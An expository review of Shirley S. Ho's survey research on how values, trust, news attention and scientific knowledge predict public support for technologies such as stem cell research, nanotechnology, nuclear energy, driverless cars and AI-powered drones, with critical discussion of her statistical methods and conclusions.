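# Shirley S. Ho on how values, trust and news media shape attitudes to new technologies

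## Two models of public attitudes and Ho's first tests of them

Shirley S. Ho is President's Chair Professor in Communication Studies at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. She earned her master's degree (2005) and doctorate (2008) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Her university profile lists nuclear and renewable energy, driverless cars, cultured meat and nano-enabled food among the subjects of her research on public opinion. She has repeatedly studied how people judge technologies they barely understand. They may use what they know of the science, or fall back on their values, whom they trust and what they have picked up from the news.

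Ho does not appear to have set out her framework in any one work. Readers have to piece it together from separate studies, most of them co-authored. Her talk *Science Literacy or Value Predispositions?* (Ho, 2017) comes closest to an overview, but it deals only with nuclear energy.

### Knowledge deficits and cognitive misers

The older of the two models she tests is the knowledge-deficit model, which she calls the scientific literacy model. It holds that people oppose a technology because they lack scientific knowledge, so teaching them raises support. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, trace it to research programmes of the 1980s, which found that Americans and Europeans knew little textbook science at a time when scientists feared they would lose their funding because of public suspicion. Besley (2010), in *Current research on public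 perceptions of nanotechnology*, points out that science communication scholars mostly use "deficit model" to criticise scientists who expect knowledge to bring acceptance.

Much of the serious work behind the model comes from the American political scientist Jon Miller, whom Ho, Leong and colleagues (2019) cite as a leading proponent in *Science Literacy or Value Predisposition?*. Miller uses the term "civic scientific literacy" for a grasp of scientific facts, scientific method and the effects of science on society. Surveys usually test only the facts, with true-or-false statements such as "all radioactivity is man-made". Some evidence supports the model. Allum and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were slightly more favourable to science in general, even after allowing for other differences between them. The link varied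 little between countries and a good deal more between fields of science. One British study they review found a negative link for research on human embryos.

In the rival model, the cognitive miser model, people save mental effort by judging technologies with shortcuts called heuristics, such as trusting scientists or following their religion or the general tone of the news. The psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor popularised the phrase "cognitive miser" in their textbook *Social Cognition*. Dietram Scheufele, a Wisconsin professor and Ho's frequent co-author, and Bruce Lewenstein of Cornell University applied the idea to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. In *Study examines public attitudes on nanotechnology*, a UW–Madison news release on their survey, Scheufele compares the public to people who search for lost keys under the street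 light because that is where they can see.

Their survey shows why the two models are hard to tell apart. Only 16 percent of respondents felt even somewhat informed about nanotechnology. Support was 59 percent among those who had at least heard of it and 28 percent among those who had not. This difference seems to fit the knowledge-deficit model, but Scheufele attributed it to the news coverage, which was sparse and mostly treated nanotechnology as a science or business story. People who had heard of it had probably absorbed the coverage's favorable tone along with whatever facts they remembered.

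A survey must measure knowledge, values, trust and media use in the same people to test which model is right. If the knowledge-deficit model is right, people who score well on a science quiz should be clearly more favourable to new technologies than others of the same age, education and religion. If the cognitive miser model is right, most of that difference should disappear once the analysis controls for values, trust and media use, and these should predict attitudes better than quiz scores do.

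### Values as a filter

Ho's American studies focus mainly on two values, religiosity and deference to scientific authority. She calls such lasting outlooks value predispositions. Deference to scientific authority is a general readiness to leave decisions about science to scientists. Lee and Scheufele, in *The Influence of Knowledge and Deference Toward Scientific Authority* (2006), measured it by asking how far people agreed with three statements, including "Scientists know best what is good for the public."

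A value can affect an attitude directly, as when religious people are on average less keen on a technology. It can also act as what Ho calls a perceptual filter, changing how a fact affects a person's judgement. Suppose two people both know that researchers obtain embryonic stem cells from human embryos a few days old. If one of them believes that an embryo is a person, this fact is reason enough to object to the research. The other may see it as a reassuring technical detail and support the research.

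In a statistical model the filter appears as an interaction between two predictors:

support = a + b × knowledge + c × religiosity + d × (knowledge × religiosity)

One more unit of knowledge then goes with a change in support of b + d × religiosity. If d is zero, that change is the same for everybody. If b is positive and d is negative, the change shrinks as religiosity rises, and at some level of religiosity it may reach zero. The same reasoning applies to perceived benefits. *Religious beliefs and public attitudes toward nanotechnology*, a paper Scheufele led and Ho co-wrote, describes a religious filter as "more than a simple correlation" between religiosity and attitudes, in a passage Khan (2008) quotes in *Fear of a nanotech planet?* Such a filter requires the link between perceived benefits and support for the technology to vary with how religious people are.

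Ho sometimes uses these terms more loosely. In their 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues count trust as a value predisposition and treat perceived benefits, risks and costs as further heuristics. This wider use makes the cognitive miser model easier to confirm, since seeing great benefits in a technology is already close to supporting it.

### What the regressions measure

Ho mainly uses hierarchical regression, a statistical method that adds groups of predictors in a chosen order and measures how much each group improves the prediction. The order follows an assumed chain of causes. Demographics such as age and sex go in first, because opinions cannot change them. Values come next, then media use, then knowledge, and finally perceived risks and benefits, which are assumed to affect attitudes most directly.

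This analysis produces two numbers. Explained variance (R²) is the share of the differences between people's answers that the predictors account for, from 0 percent if they are useless to 100 percent if they predict every answer exactly. The standardised coefficient (β) of a predictor is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in that predictor when the others are held constant. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Because β has no units, researchers can use it to compare predictors measured on different scales, such as a quiz score and a measure of deference.

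Lee and Scheufele analyzed a 2004 telephone survey of 706 Americans. Demographics explained 9 percent of the variance in support for nanotechnology, use of science media added 11.5, and knowledge and deference together added 9.5, for a total of 30 percent. In the full model, knowledge had a β of .07 and deference a β of .31. About one and a half more correct answers on a six-question quiz was associated with less than half a point more support on a scale from 2 to 20. A comparable increase in deference was associated with about 1.6 points more.

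Knowledge is still more weakly correlated with support than deference is after the usual correction for unreliable measurement. Reliability is an index of how consistently a set of questions measures one thing, and low reliability tends to make a predictor look weaker than it is. The quiz had a reliability of .56, against .65 for the deference items. The correction raises the simple correlation between knowledge and support from .21 to about .28, and the one between deference and support from .41 to about .51.

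The same survey illustrates mediation, a pattern in which one factor is linked to an outcome through another. People who followed science on television were more deferential to scientists, and deferential people were more supportive, so deference accounted for part of the link between television and support. The mediation was partial because a direct link also remained (β = .19). Web use was linked to support only through knowledge.

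When two predictors overlap, whatever they explain together is attributed to the one entered first, so a model that enters values before knowledge will tend to show a smaller contribution from knowledge. The final β does not depend on the order of entry, but it can omit indirect effects. If learning about a technology leads people to see more benefits in it, and the model holds perceived benefits constant, the coefficient for knowledge will not include that effect. A small β for knowledge in a full model is therefore weaker evidence against the knowledge-deficit model than it looks.

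### Stem cells, 2008

Ho's first major test came out of her doctoral years. *Effects of value predispositions, mass media use, and knowledge on public attitudes* (Ho, Brossard and Scheufele, 2008) examined attitudes to embryonic stem cell research, then a live issue in American politics, using a national panel survey with three waves of interviews between 2002 and 2005. Ho and her colleagues started from psychology's heuristic-systematic model, which holds that people use shortcuts and careful reasoning side by side. They expected values and knowledge to complement each other, and did not set out to refute the literacy model.

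Values shaped attitudes most, the news media somewhat less, and knowledge only a little. Knowledge affected support less among conservatives, the highly religious and people with little deference to scientific authority. In a university news report, *Scientific information largely ignored when forming opinions about stem cell research*, Nicole Miller (2008) writes that knowledge made no difference among people for whom religion played a strong role, while less religious people who understood the science viewed the research more favourably.

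Ignorance does not explain the religious respondents' position, since Scheufele told the university that many of them were already highly informed. But many Americans did feel they lacked knowledge. Scheufele (2011) reports in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?*, using the study's data, that 60 percent thought they did not know a lot about stem cell research and 69 percent agreed that scientific findings are often hard for people like them to understand. One would expect people in that position to rely on shortcuts. However, a religious objection to destroying embryos can be a considered moral view rather than a shortcut in the cognitive miser's sense, and the survey data cannot be used to distinguish the two.

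So the knowledge-deficit model holds for only some Americans. If the association is causal, a campaign to teach the public about stem cells would win over the less religious without changing the views of the devout, which would widen the gap between them. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, a later review of work on stem cells, nanotechnology and climate change, similarly reports that the most knowledgeable members of different social groups tend to be the furthest apart in their views. Because the 2008 study interviewed its panel repeatedly, it gives somewhat better evidence of what came first than a one-off survey would, but it cannot rule out some other trait that drives both a person's values and their view of stem cells.

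### Nanotechnology, 2010 and 2011

Nanotechnology made a useful second case because hardly anyone had a settled opinion about it and it raises no moral question as plain as the status of the embryo. In *Making sense of policy choices*, Ho, Scheufele and Corley (2010) used a nationally representative telephone survey of 1,015 American adults to examine which factors were linked to support for federal funding of the field. Highly religious people were less supportive, while people who deferred more to scientific authority were more supportive. Trust in scientists and perceived risks and benefits were also linked to support, but factual scientific knowledge was not significantly linked to it.

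One finding fits the cognitive miser model badly. People who thought over the science news they came across, which the paper calls elaborative processing, were more supportive of funding, though the model assumes that people avoid such effort. Ho and colleagues suggest that thinking about the news gives people a better framework for forming an opinion than isolated facts do. If so, the study gives at least as much reason to doubt that the quiz measures understanding as to doubt that understanding affects support.

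The null result for knowledge is also less firm than a single paper makes it seem. Besley tabulates the nanotechnology surveys published up to 2010 and marks which of them used the same data. Scheufele and Corley, Ho's co-authors on the 2010 paper, also analyzed the same 2007 survey with Cacciatore, using different predictors. They found that knowledge of nanotechnology did predict support for funding and that religion did not. The respondents were the same, so changing the predictors was enough to reverse both results. The positive association with science media use is more consistent across the surveys in Besley's table, though Cacciatore and colleagues found it for television but not for newspapers or the web.

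Ho also co-wrote a comparison of the United States with Europe that provides separate evidence on religion. Devitt (2008), in *For nano, religion in U.S. dictates a wary view*, reports that people in more religious countries were less likely to regard nanotechnology as morally acceptable, even after the researchers controlled for science education and research output. About a quarter of Americans said it was not acceptable, the highest share in the study. However, national averages cannot show whether the religious individuals in a country are the ones who object. Italy also does not fit the pattern neatly, since it had the smallest share of people who called nanotechnology unacceptable, even though the report names it among the more religious and more wary countries.

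Ho, Scheufele and Corley (2011), in *Value Predispositions, Mass Media, and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology*, compared the public with nanotechnology experts to test whether people use shortcuts only to make up for a lack of knowledge. If so, experts should hardly need them. The public saw greater risks and smaller benefits than the experts did and was less willing to fund the research. An earlier report, described in Arizona State University's *Nanotech's impacts worry scientists*, had found leading scientists more worried than the public. The two results could both hold if the scientists worried mainly about health and the environment, while the public's worries ranged more widely. When judging risk, members of the public drew on their religious beliefs, while experts drew on their trust in scientists. Deference, science media use and trust in scientists affected how both groups saw the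 benefits, but they affected the public more strongly. Experts also relied on fewer such cues when deciding about funding.

These results partly support each model. Experts rely on shortcuts less than the public does, as one would expect if knowledge partly replaces them, but they still use them. Their shortcut may also differ from the public's, even when the survey question is the same. A nanotechnologist who trusts scientists is trusting colleagues whose methods and track record he or she can check, so this trust comes partly from knowledge.

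## Whether knowledge or shortcuts better predict support

The American surveys' findings about knowledge varied with the predictors the researchers included. Pooling many surveys by different teams makes a result less dependent on any one team's choice of predictors. Ho and colleagues did this for nuclear energy in a 2019 meta-analysis of 34 studies with 32,938 participants in total. They averaged the correlations between people's views of nuclear power and their knowledge, trust and other characteristics. A correlation (r) ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variance in one measure that the other explains.

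### Nuclear energy

People who trusted the government and other authorities saw much greater benefits in nuclear energy (r = .52). Knowledge was unrelated to perceived benefits (−.01), though only two studies measured both. Acceptance of nuclear energy correlated with perceived benefits (.48) and perceived costs (−.45), and more weakly with knowledge (−.16), perceived risk (−.16) and trust (.13).

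Ho and colleagues conclude that values and other heuristics shape attitudes more than knowledge does. But trust explains less of the variance in acceptance than knowledge does, about 1.7 percent compared with 2.6 percent. Perceived benefits explain 23 percent and perceived costs 20 percent, so the conclusion about shortcuts depends on counting these as heuristics. They may be, if people judge by a vague impression that nuclear power is clean or expensive. But the costs in question were mainly those of building and running the plants and the price of the electricity, which someone who had studied the subject for years would also weigh. The correlations don't show whether people relied on a vague impression or a considered estimate.

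The cost figure is uncertain in any case. It comes from four studies, and the paper misprints its confidence interval (the range that plausibly contains the true value) as .76 to .03. If a minus sign is missing before the .76, the range includes zero and the result is not significant. The abstract lists cost among the factors that matter, but the summary of the results omits it.

The negative correlation between knowledge and acceptance is the main problem for the knowledge-deficit model. Ho and colleagues suggest that the studies measured knowledge in too many ways, most of them testing general science rather than nuclear energy. But poor measurement would normally pull a correlation towards zero, not reverse its sign. The average also hides a lot of disagreement, since real differences between the six studies, rather than chance, account for 96 percent of the variation in their results.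 Where a study gave only regression coefficients, Ho and colleagues converted them into correlations by adding .05 to the positive ones and leaving the negative ones unchanged, so the averages mix raw correlations with figures that already adjust for other predictors.

### Driverless cars

The pooled studies had no common set of predictors, so they cannot show how well knowledge predicts support when trust and values are held constant in the same people. Ho's own surveys in Singapore can show this. In *Driving without the brain?*, Ho, Leow and Leung (2020) analysed 1,006 adults' willingness to use driverless cars. Affect, or people's feelings about the technology, mattered most. People with warmer feelings were more willing to use the cars, partly because they saw greater benefits in them.

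Neither general science knowledge nor knowledge of autonomous vehicles had a significant relationship with willingness, according to a press release from Nanyang Technological University (2021). Ho carried out the survey online in 2018. In *What shapes our views of self-driving vehicles*, Ho adds that deference to scientists and attention to media also had an effect. She also reports that respondents were only mildly inclined to use the cars and thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

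In a sample of about 1,000 people, a standardised coefficient has to reach roughly .06 to be significant. The survey is therefore evidence against a large effect of knowledge, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Knowledge is also hard to compare with affect. Someone who feels good about driverless cars is already close to being willing to ride in one, and may feel that way because of something they have read.

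### Delivery drones

*Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence* (Cheung and Ho, 2026) is the fullest test of the two models on an AI application. Ho and Justin Cheung, a colleague at Nanyang, wanted to know whether the driverless-car result would hold for a newer technology, since several other teams had recently found that people who know more about AI are more willing to accept it. They surveyed 1,002 citizens and permanent residents of Singapore online in April and May 2023. Respondents first had to spend at least 30 seconds on a page explaining what an autonomous delivery drone is. They then took a ten-item true-or-false quiz and rated, among other things, how much they trusted what scientists, authorities and business leaders said about the drones. Support meant agreeing that Singapore should develop the drones, deploy them and fund research on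 them.

Knowledge correlated with support at .25, so by itself it explains about 6 percent of the variance. When Cheung and Ho added it after demographics, propensity to trust AI and news media attention, it explained only another 0.8 percent. Its β was .10 at that step, fell to .04 (no longer distinguishable from zero) when they added the credibility of the three sources, and fell to .02 when they added perceived risks and benefits.

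Much of the drop from 6 percent to 0.8 comes from the order in which Cheung and Ho entered the variables. They put media attention before knowledge because people probably learn about drones from the news. That is a reasonable guess about causes, but it means that anything people learned from the news counts towards media attention and not knowledge. Leaving demographics aside, the correlations in the paper imply that knowledge would have added nearly 3 percent instead of 0.8 if it had been entered before media attention. That is still far below the 19.3 percent that propensity to trust AI added.

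The order also works against perceived benefits, which were entered last, together with perceived risks. The two explained a further 4.5 percent of the variance, after source credibility had added 16.8 percent. In their discussion, Cheung and Ho attribute the 16.8 percent to risks and benefits, but their regression table lists it under credibility. To avoid the problem of order, they also calculated relative weights, which do not depend on it. These weights divide the explained variance among the predictors, including the part that several predictors explain jointly. Including the small weights of the demographic controls, they add up to 52.2, the percentage of variance that the whole model explains.

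| Predictor | Correlation with support | Final β | Relative weight (% of variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits | .59 | .29 | 12.4 |
| Credibility of authorities | .60 | .24 | 11.8 |
| Credibility of scientists | .59 | .21 | 10.8 |
| Propensity to trust AI | .46 | .11 | 5.5 |
| News media attention | .43 | .11 | 4.9 |
| Credibility of business leaders | .42 | −.05 (not significant) | 3.5 |
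| Knowledge | .25 | .02 (not significant) | 1.3 |
| Perceived risks | .06 (not significant) | −.09 | 0.5 |

Knowledge also scores low on this measure, but still higher than perceived risks, which the paper counts among the heuristics that predict support. Perceived risks were nearly unrelated to support before the model accounted for perceived benefits, because people who saw more benefits in drones also tended to see more risks (r = .27). Among people who saw equal benefits, those who saw more risks were slightly less supportive.

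Business leaders' credibility stops predicting support for a similar reason. People who believed business leaders also tended to believe scientists (r = .62), so business leaders' credibility added nothing once the model included scientists' credibility. Cheung and Ho suspect that the public thinks business leaders mainly look after their own commercial interests. They may be right, and respondents did trust business leaders least of the three. But "scientists" included engineers and programmers who work for drone companies, so respondents were hardly rejecting industry as a whole.

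Cheung and Ho then asked whether knowledge might affect support through the other predictors. In a mediation model, each additional correct quiz answer was associated with .033 points more support, on a five-point scale, through perceived benefits, and about .02 points more through each of the credibility of scientists and the credibility of authorities. Knowledgeable people also saw slightly greater risks, which was associated with .004 points less support per correct answer. Together, these paths add up to roughly .07 points per correct answer, or about a third of a point for five more correct answers. Once these paths were accounted for, knowledge had no significant direct link to support.

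The path through benefits fits the knowledge-deficit model, but the path through credibility is harder to interpret. People who understand drones may be better able to recognize the scientists' expertise, or people who already trust scientists may learn more from them.

The mediation model may overstate the indirect path because it controls for demographics and past use of drones but not for media attention or propensity to trust AI. People who follow drone news closely tend to know more, see greater benefits and trust scientists more, so some of the apparent effect of knowledge may come from following the news.

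Cheung and Ho conclude that the cognitive miser model better explains what immediately predicts support, but they add that the two models "may co-exist rather than being mutually exclusive". Ho and colleagues made a similar argument in 2008, treating values and knowledge as complementary influences on views of stem cell research. The drone data show that knowledge adds little to a prediction that already includes trust and perceived benefits, but knowledge could still have helped to form both.

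### The best case for knowledge

The drone quiz was poorly suited to detecting an effect of knowledge. Respondents averaged 3.66 correct answers out of ten, and most scored between one and six. Cheung and Ho acknowledge a floor effect, meaning that scores bunched near the bottom of the scale, which makes relationships with other variables hard to detect. Tossing a coin for each item would have averaged five. Respondents did worse because the instructions told them not to guess and "not sure" counted as wrong, so the quiz partly measures how willing people are to answer when unsure.

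The content of the quiz also matters. Some items tested whether people knew that drones deliver pizzas or carry cameras. Others had correct answers that might put people off, such as that autonomous drone delivery was not legal in Singapore and that the law was unclear about who would be responsible for an accident. Knowing these things would not obviously make anyone keener on drones.

Other researchers report better results for knowledge. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge as a key determinant of public support for autonomous vehicles*, ran five studies with 4,112 people in China. In the first, people who answered more of 15 science questions correctly were more supportive of autonomous vehicles (β = .11). In the second, people who knew more about the vehicles themselves were also more supportive (β = .10). Both results are statistically significant, but each kind of knowledge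 explains only about 1 percent of the variance in support, and these analyses did not control for trust, feelings or perceived benefits. In Cheung and Ho's survey, also without controls, the link between knowledge and support was more than twice as strong.

Tan and colleagues' third study also helps explain why Ho found no significant effect of knowledge for driverless cars. Respondents imagined autonomous vehicles driving on public roads, carrying their friends or family, or carrying themselves. In the Chinese data, tested knowledge significantly predicted support only for having the vehicles on public roads. Ho's survey asked about willingness to use the cars, which is closest to imagining oneself inside one.

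An experiment would be stronger evidence, and Tan and colleagues ran a limited one. They had 808 people read three paragraphs about autonomous vehicles, tested them on the content and measured their support before and after. People who answered more questions correctly became slightly more supportive (β = .10). But everyone read the same text, so the comparison is between people who absorbed it well and people who did not, and the two groups may already have differed in interest or patience. Support rose for 45.5 percent of the readers and fell for 34.7 percent, which few advocates of the deficit model would consider a success.

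Studies of AI literacy tend to find larger effects. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* surveyed 1,482 students and found a correlation of .285 between literacy and favourable attitudes to AI. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* found that trainee teachers' literacy was linked directly to positive attitudes, but to negative attitudes only through anxiety about AI. A review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), describes the evidence on literacy as nuanced.

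One reason for caution is that measures of AI knowledge tend to record what people believe they know. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, found that self-reported literacy does not match test results well. In Tan and colleagues' first two studies, self-assessed knowledge predicted support two to three times as strongly as tested knowledge did (β = .23 and .31). Feeling comfortable with a technology is probably part of liking it, so self-ratings may reflect confidence or enthusiasm rather than knowledge.

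Objective tests of knowledge can even reverse the result. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were typically keener to use it. They were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at it, even though they thought it less capable and less ethical and feared it more. The pattern held for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny, but reversed for tasks that do not. Steering a parcel across a city presumably does not seem to need those qualities, which would fit the positive correlation in the drone survey. If Tully and colleagues are right, whether knowledge raises support for AI depends on what the AI is doing.

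Ho's strongest evidence that knowledge predicts support comes from nuclear energy. She, Rui Xiong and Agnes Chuah used a door-to-door survey of 1,000 adult Singaporeans about a possible nuclear research reactor for medical purposes. People relied mainly on religiosity, perceived benefits and trust in the authorities, according to the summary in Nanyang Technological University's *New articles in IJPOR & Energy Policy!* (2021). But tested knowledge of nuclear energy also predicted support, as Cheung and Ho note when comparing the study with their own.

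The type of knowledge may matter. Ho and Chuah's *Thinking, not talking, predicts knowledge level* separates general science knowledge from two kinds of nuclear knowledge, that of the scientific principles (content knowledge) and that of how people apply them in particular situations (contextual knowledge). In the reactor study, the effect of contextual knowledge on support varied with people's heuristics, which is the perceptual filter from Ho's American work. *Why support nuclear energy?*, a survey of five Southeast Asian countries, found similar filtering by trust and by perceived risks and benefits. Most of the regressions average over everyone, which can make knowledge look unimportant even when it has a considerable effect on support among part of the public.

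It is unclear why tested knowledge would predict support for a reactor but not for a drone. Cheung and Ho speculate that people rely on shortcuts when a threat feels close and reason more carefully when it feels remote. They did not measure how close either threat felt, and it is hard to see why a reactor on a small island would seem more remote than a delivery drone.

### What counts as a value

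The reactor study kept religiosity among its predictors, but elsewhere the shortcuts Ho contrasts with knowledge have changed a great deal. In the 2008 stem cell paper, value predispositions were religiosity, political ideology and deference to scientific authority. The 2019 meta-analysis applied the term to trust. The driverless-car paper applied it to affect, and Nanyang Technological University's press release on that research also included perceptions of the cars' risks and benefits.

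The distinction matters because most people acquire their religion and politics long before they hear of a new technology, so these can hardly result from liking it. But liking a technology can easily shape someone's feelings about driverless cars or lead them to believe that drones will shorten delivery times. When such feelings and beliefs predict support better than a science quiz does, that doesn't show that lasting values would too.

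The drone study measured no values in the original sense, such as religiosity, ideology or deference to scientific authority. Its closest measure of a lasting disposition was propensity to trust AI, which Cheung and Ho measured with statements such as "I have a strong tendency to trust artificial intelligence systems". But that is already an attitude to the technology that flies the drone. The credibility of scientists is also different from deference to scientific authority, because a person can believe what engineers report about the risks of drones and still want elected politicians to decide whether to allow them.

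## How trust and news coverage enter attitudes to AI

There are also several kinds of trust. A traveller might trust the agency that licenses an air taxi but not the software that flies it, the engineers who wrote that software or the newspaper that covers it. Researchers on trust in AI have mostly asked about the software alone. In her recent work on drones and driverless cars, Ho asks about these kinds of trust separately and examines how each relates to following the news.

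### The machine and its makers

*Trust in artificial intelligence, trust in engineers, and news media* (Ho and Cheung, 2024) studied autonomous passenger drones, pilotless aircraft that would carry people like taxis. Its 1,002 respondents came from the same 2023 survey as the delivery-drone study, so the drone papers' findings do not independently confirm each other.

They started from UTAUT2, a model that predicts people's use of a technology from habit, whether they have the means to use it, whether people around them favour it, and how useful, easy, enjoyable and affordable they find it. They added news media attention, trust in the AI system, trust in its engineers, and attitude, meaning how favourably people view using the drones.

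Trust in the system predicted intention to use the drones both directly and through attitude, while trust in the engineers predicted it only through attitude. Perhaps confidence in the engineers improves people's general opinion of the drones, but people need confidence in the machine itself to ride in one. However, the lack of a significant direct link is weak evidence that none exists, especially when the model already includes a closely related kind of trust. Attitude is also so close to intention that almost anything linked to one will be linked to the other.

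Several of UTAUT2's own factors also predicted intended use directly, as did attention to news media. People who were more attentive to the news trusted both the system and the engineers more, by about the same amount. Ho and Cheung interpret this as the news influencing trust. Another possible explanation is that people who already like and trust new technology follow the news about it.

### Believing that an AI can be explained

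In *Explainable AI and Trust* (2025), Cheung and Ho propose a more detailed account of how the news leads people to support passenger drones. "Explainable AI" is their field's term for AI whose decisions and inner workings ordinary users can understand. In the first step, people who follow general AI news more closely are more likely to believe that the workings of the drones' AI can be explained. Cheung and Ho call this belief perceived explainability.

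People who hold this belief also trust the AI more in three respects. They are more confident that it operates well (trust in performance), that its objectives match their own (trust in purpose), and that it makes decisions appropriately (trust in process). Only trust in performance led to support, according to Ho's summary in NTU Singapore's *New pub on Perceptions of AI-powered drones in PUS (with Cheung)*.

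Perceived explainability is a belief people hold before they have any contact with the system. They can hold it without having understood an explanation, or even received one. Cheung and Ho write that people who followed the news "felt they understood the AI better", and a lively article that explains very little could produce that feeling. The delivery-drone part of the survey gives some idea of the gap between following the news and knowing about a technology. Attention to drone news correlated with drone quiz scores at only .33, so the two shared about 11 percent of their variance. The belief might also come from trust rather than lead to it, since someone who already trusts a system may assume its makers could explain it if asked.

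So Cheung and Ho go further than their data when they conclude that the study "firmly establishes" the importance of explainable AI for public perceptions. They do call for the experiments that would settle the matter, varying the medium, style and content of an explanation and measuring the effect on trust. An explanation might well reduce trust in some cases, for instance by drawing attention to situations that the AI handles badly.

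Trust in performance, purpose and process probably go together in most people. This overlap may explain why trust in purpose and process showed no separate effect, as with business leaders' credibility in the delivery-drone study. People may still care a great deal about an AI's purpose. There is also little dispute about the purpose of an air taxi. Trust in purpose might matter more for an AI that screens job applicants, because people disagree about what it should look for.

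A companion paper published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 found the same pattern for the engineers. NTU Singapore's *Trust in engineers’ skills drives use of unmanned ‘flying cars’* (2026) reports that favourable attitudes and willingness to fly went with trust in the engineers' technical ability, but not with trust in their ethics or concern for passengers' welfare. The summary says people gain trust in the engineers when someone explains the algorithms to them. But the study, also a survey of about 1,000 people in Singapore, can show only that people who find the AI explainable tend to think its engineers skilled, not that explaining the AI would change anyone's mind.

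### What people say they want from institutions

Surveys can miss qualities their designers didn't think of, so Goh and Ho (2024) held six focus groups with members of the public in Singapore to find out what else people look for in organisations involved in introducing driverless vehicles. *Trustworthiness of Policymakers, Technology Developers, and Media Organizations Involved in Introducing AI* starts from an established model in which an organisation earns trust through ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the people it serves) and integrity. Participants also brought up acclaim, collaboration, public communication and affiliation. Goh and Ho sort the full list into four groups, based on ability, recognition, relations and principle.

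In *Trustworthiness of AI for autonomous vehicles*, a shorter account of the research, Ho and Goh explain what "acclaim" and "public communication" meant to the 56 members of the public who took part and to nine academics and industry developers. Acclaim means a strong track record, which would help a firm stand out from its competitors. Public communication means telling future passengers about new rules and research, and asking them how usable the product is. Participants expected this of both policymakers and developers, and wanted them to work with other organisations.

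Affiliation applied to media organisations. Participants thought journalists would report more rigorously if they had professional ties with the main players. This is surprising, because the same ties could make a newspaper reluctant to report a crash or question a regulator. The experts put more weight on the media's integrity. They said coverage should be objective and based on evidence, but they also wanted creative content that would show the public what AI can do.

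The public also wanted the AI to work reliably, let a human intervene when an accident is imminent, and be explainable. Some wanted the car to call for medical help after a crash and then write the accident report, which drivers thought would help settle who was liable. One developer added that the AI should drive like a careful human. It can easily brake hard or change lanes abruptly, but passengers used to gentle braking would trust it less if it did. If that is right, trust in performance depends partly on how familiar the driving feels, and even a safe manoeuvre could reduce it.

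People in these discussions named benevolence and integrity among the main things they look for, while in the drone surveys only competence predicted support. Both findings can be true because the methods measure different things. Focus groups show which qualities people think an organisation ought to have, and most people would include honesty. A regression shows which qualities distinguish supporters from sceptics. If nearly everyone in Singapore assumes that the engineers are honest, honesty will not predict support, however much people would care if they came to doubt it. The surveys also asked about engineers, while the focus groups discussed whole organisations.

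The same research team has compared the public's and developers' mental models of the technology, meaning their working ideas of how it operates and what will follow from using it. The abstract in NTU Singapore's *New pub on mental models of AI in AVs in TRF* describes seven focus groups with drivers, non-drivers and developers. These may be the same six public groups plus one of developers, so the two papers may share most of their evidence. All three kinds of participant expected benefits from driverless transport services, but they differed more over the technological and societal risks.

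This finding, published in 2025, complicates the usual advice to communicate better. A developer who describes the convenience of a driverless bus tells people something they already believe. Developers and the public disagree about what could go wrong, and developers may not know which risks the public has in mind. Ho and her student Tan Wenqi heard something similar in early 2022 from 60 parents of young children, older adults and people who have difficulty walking. Ho reports that these groups wanted proof that autonomous public transport is safe and reliable, and communication channels that address their own concerns.

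### Where news attention predicts support

Attention to the news is not associated with support for every technology. In their delivery-drone paper, Cheung and Ho compare their result with those of Ho's earlier surveys in Singapore, including one on alternative aquafeed (feed for farmed fish that replaces the usual fishmeal).

| Technology | News attention predicted support or willingness to use | Tested knowledge did |
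|---|---|---|
| Delivery drones | Yes | No |
| Driverless cars | Yes | No |
| Nuclear research reactor | No | Yes |
| Alternative fish feed | No | No |

The pattern is puzzling because people presumably learn about such things from the news, so attention to the news and knowledge should predict similar attitudes. Cheung and Ho suggest that news coverage matters more than knowledge for new technologies whose workings are hard to see. They speculate that when a threat feels close, people use shortcuts, including the news. They draw on construal level theory, a psychological theory of how people's thinking changes with how distant something feels. On this account, fish feed matters too little to most people for them to use either shortcuts or careful reasoning.

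Cheung and Ho present this as speculation, and it is hard to test on four cases. Their explanation awkwardly treats the reactor as the remote threat, and it needs a second factor, personal relevance, to account for the fish feed. Two unmeasured factors could explain almost any pattern in a table this small. The differences could also come from the surveys, which measured attention and knowledge in different ways and asked about different outcomes. And a predictor can be significant in one survey and fall just short in another even when the technologies don't really differ.

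When Cheung and Ho first entered news attention in the delivery-drone regression, its β was .31 and it added 7.1 percent to the explained variance. Adding knowledge lowered β only to .29. It fell to .16 once they added the credibility of scientists, authorities and business leaders, and to .11 with perceived risks and benefits. This suggests that most of what attention predicted overlaps with whom people believe and the risks and benefits they see, and very little with what they know. The news could be building trust and raising hopes, or trusting and hopeful people could be paying more attention to it.

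Cheung and Ho searched two Singapore newspapers and a government news service for articles on delivery drones in the country and found only 39 from the previous five years, mostly neutral or positive in tone. Yet respondents rated their attention to such news at an average of 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of them will have seen television reports, foreign news or social media posts, which the search did not cover. Even so, with so little local coverage, people who say they pay a lot of attention to news about delivery drones may mainly be expressing an interest in the subject.

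A two-wave panel study, which questions the same people twice, would help establish whether attention to news comes before trust. Academic Jobs' *Panel Study Illuminates Pathways from Social Trust to AI Acceptance* describes one with 650 participants in Singapore, in which attention to news about driverless vehicles predicted trust in developers, regulators and the media. That trust predicted confidence in the technology and greater perceived benefits. The article is a second-hand summary without figures or the researchers' names, so it deserves little weight. As with the stem cell panel, a lasting trait such as enthusiasm for technology could explain both news attention and trust.

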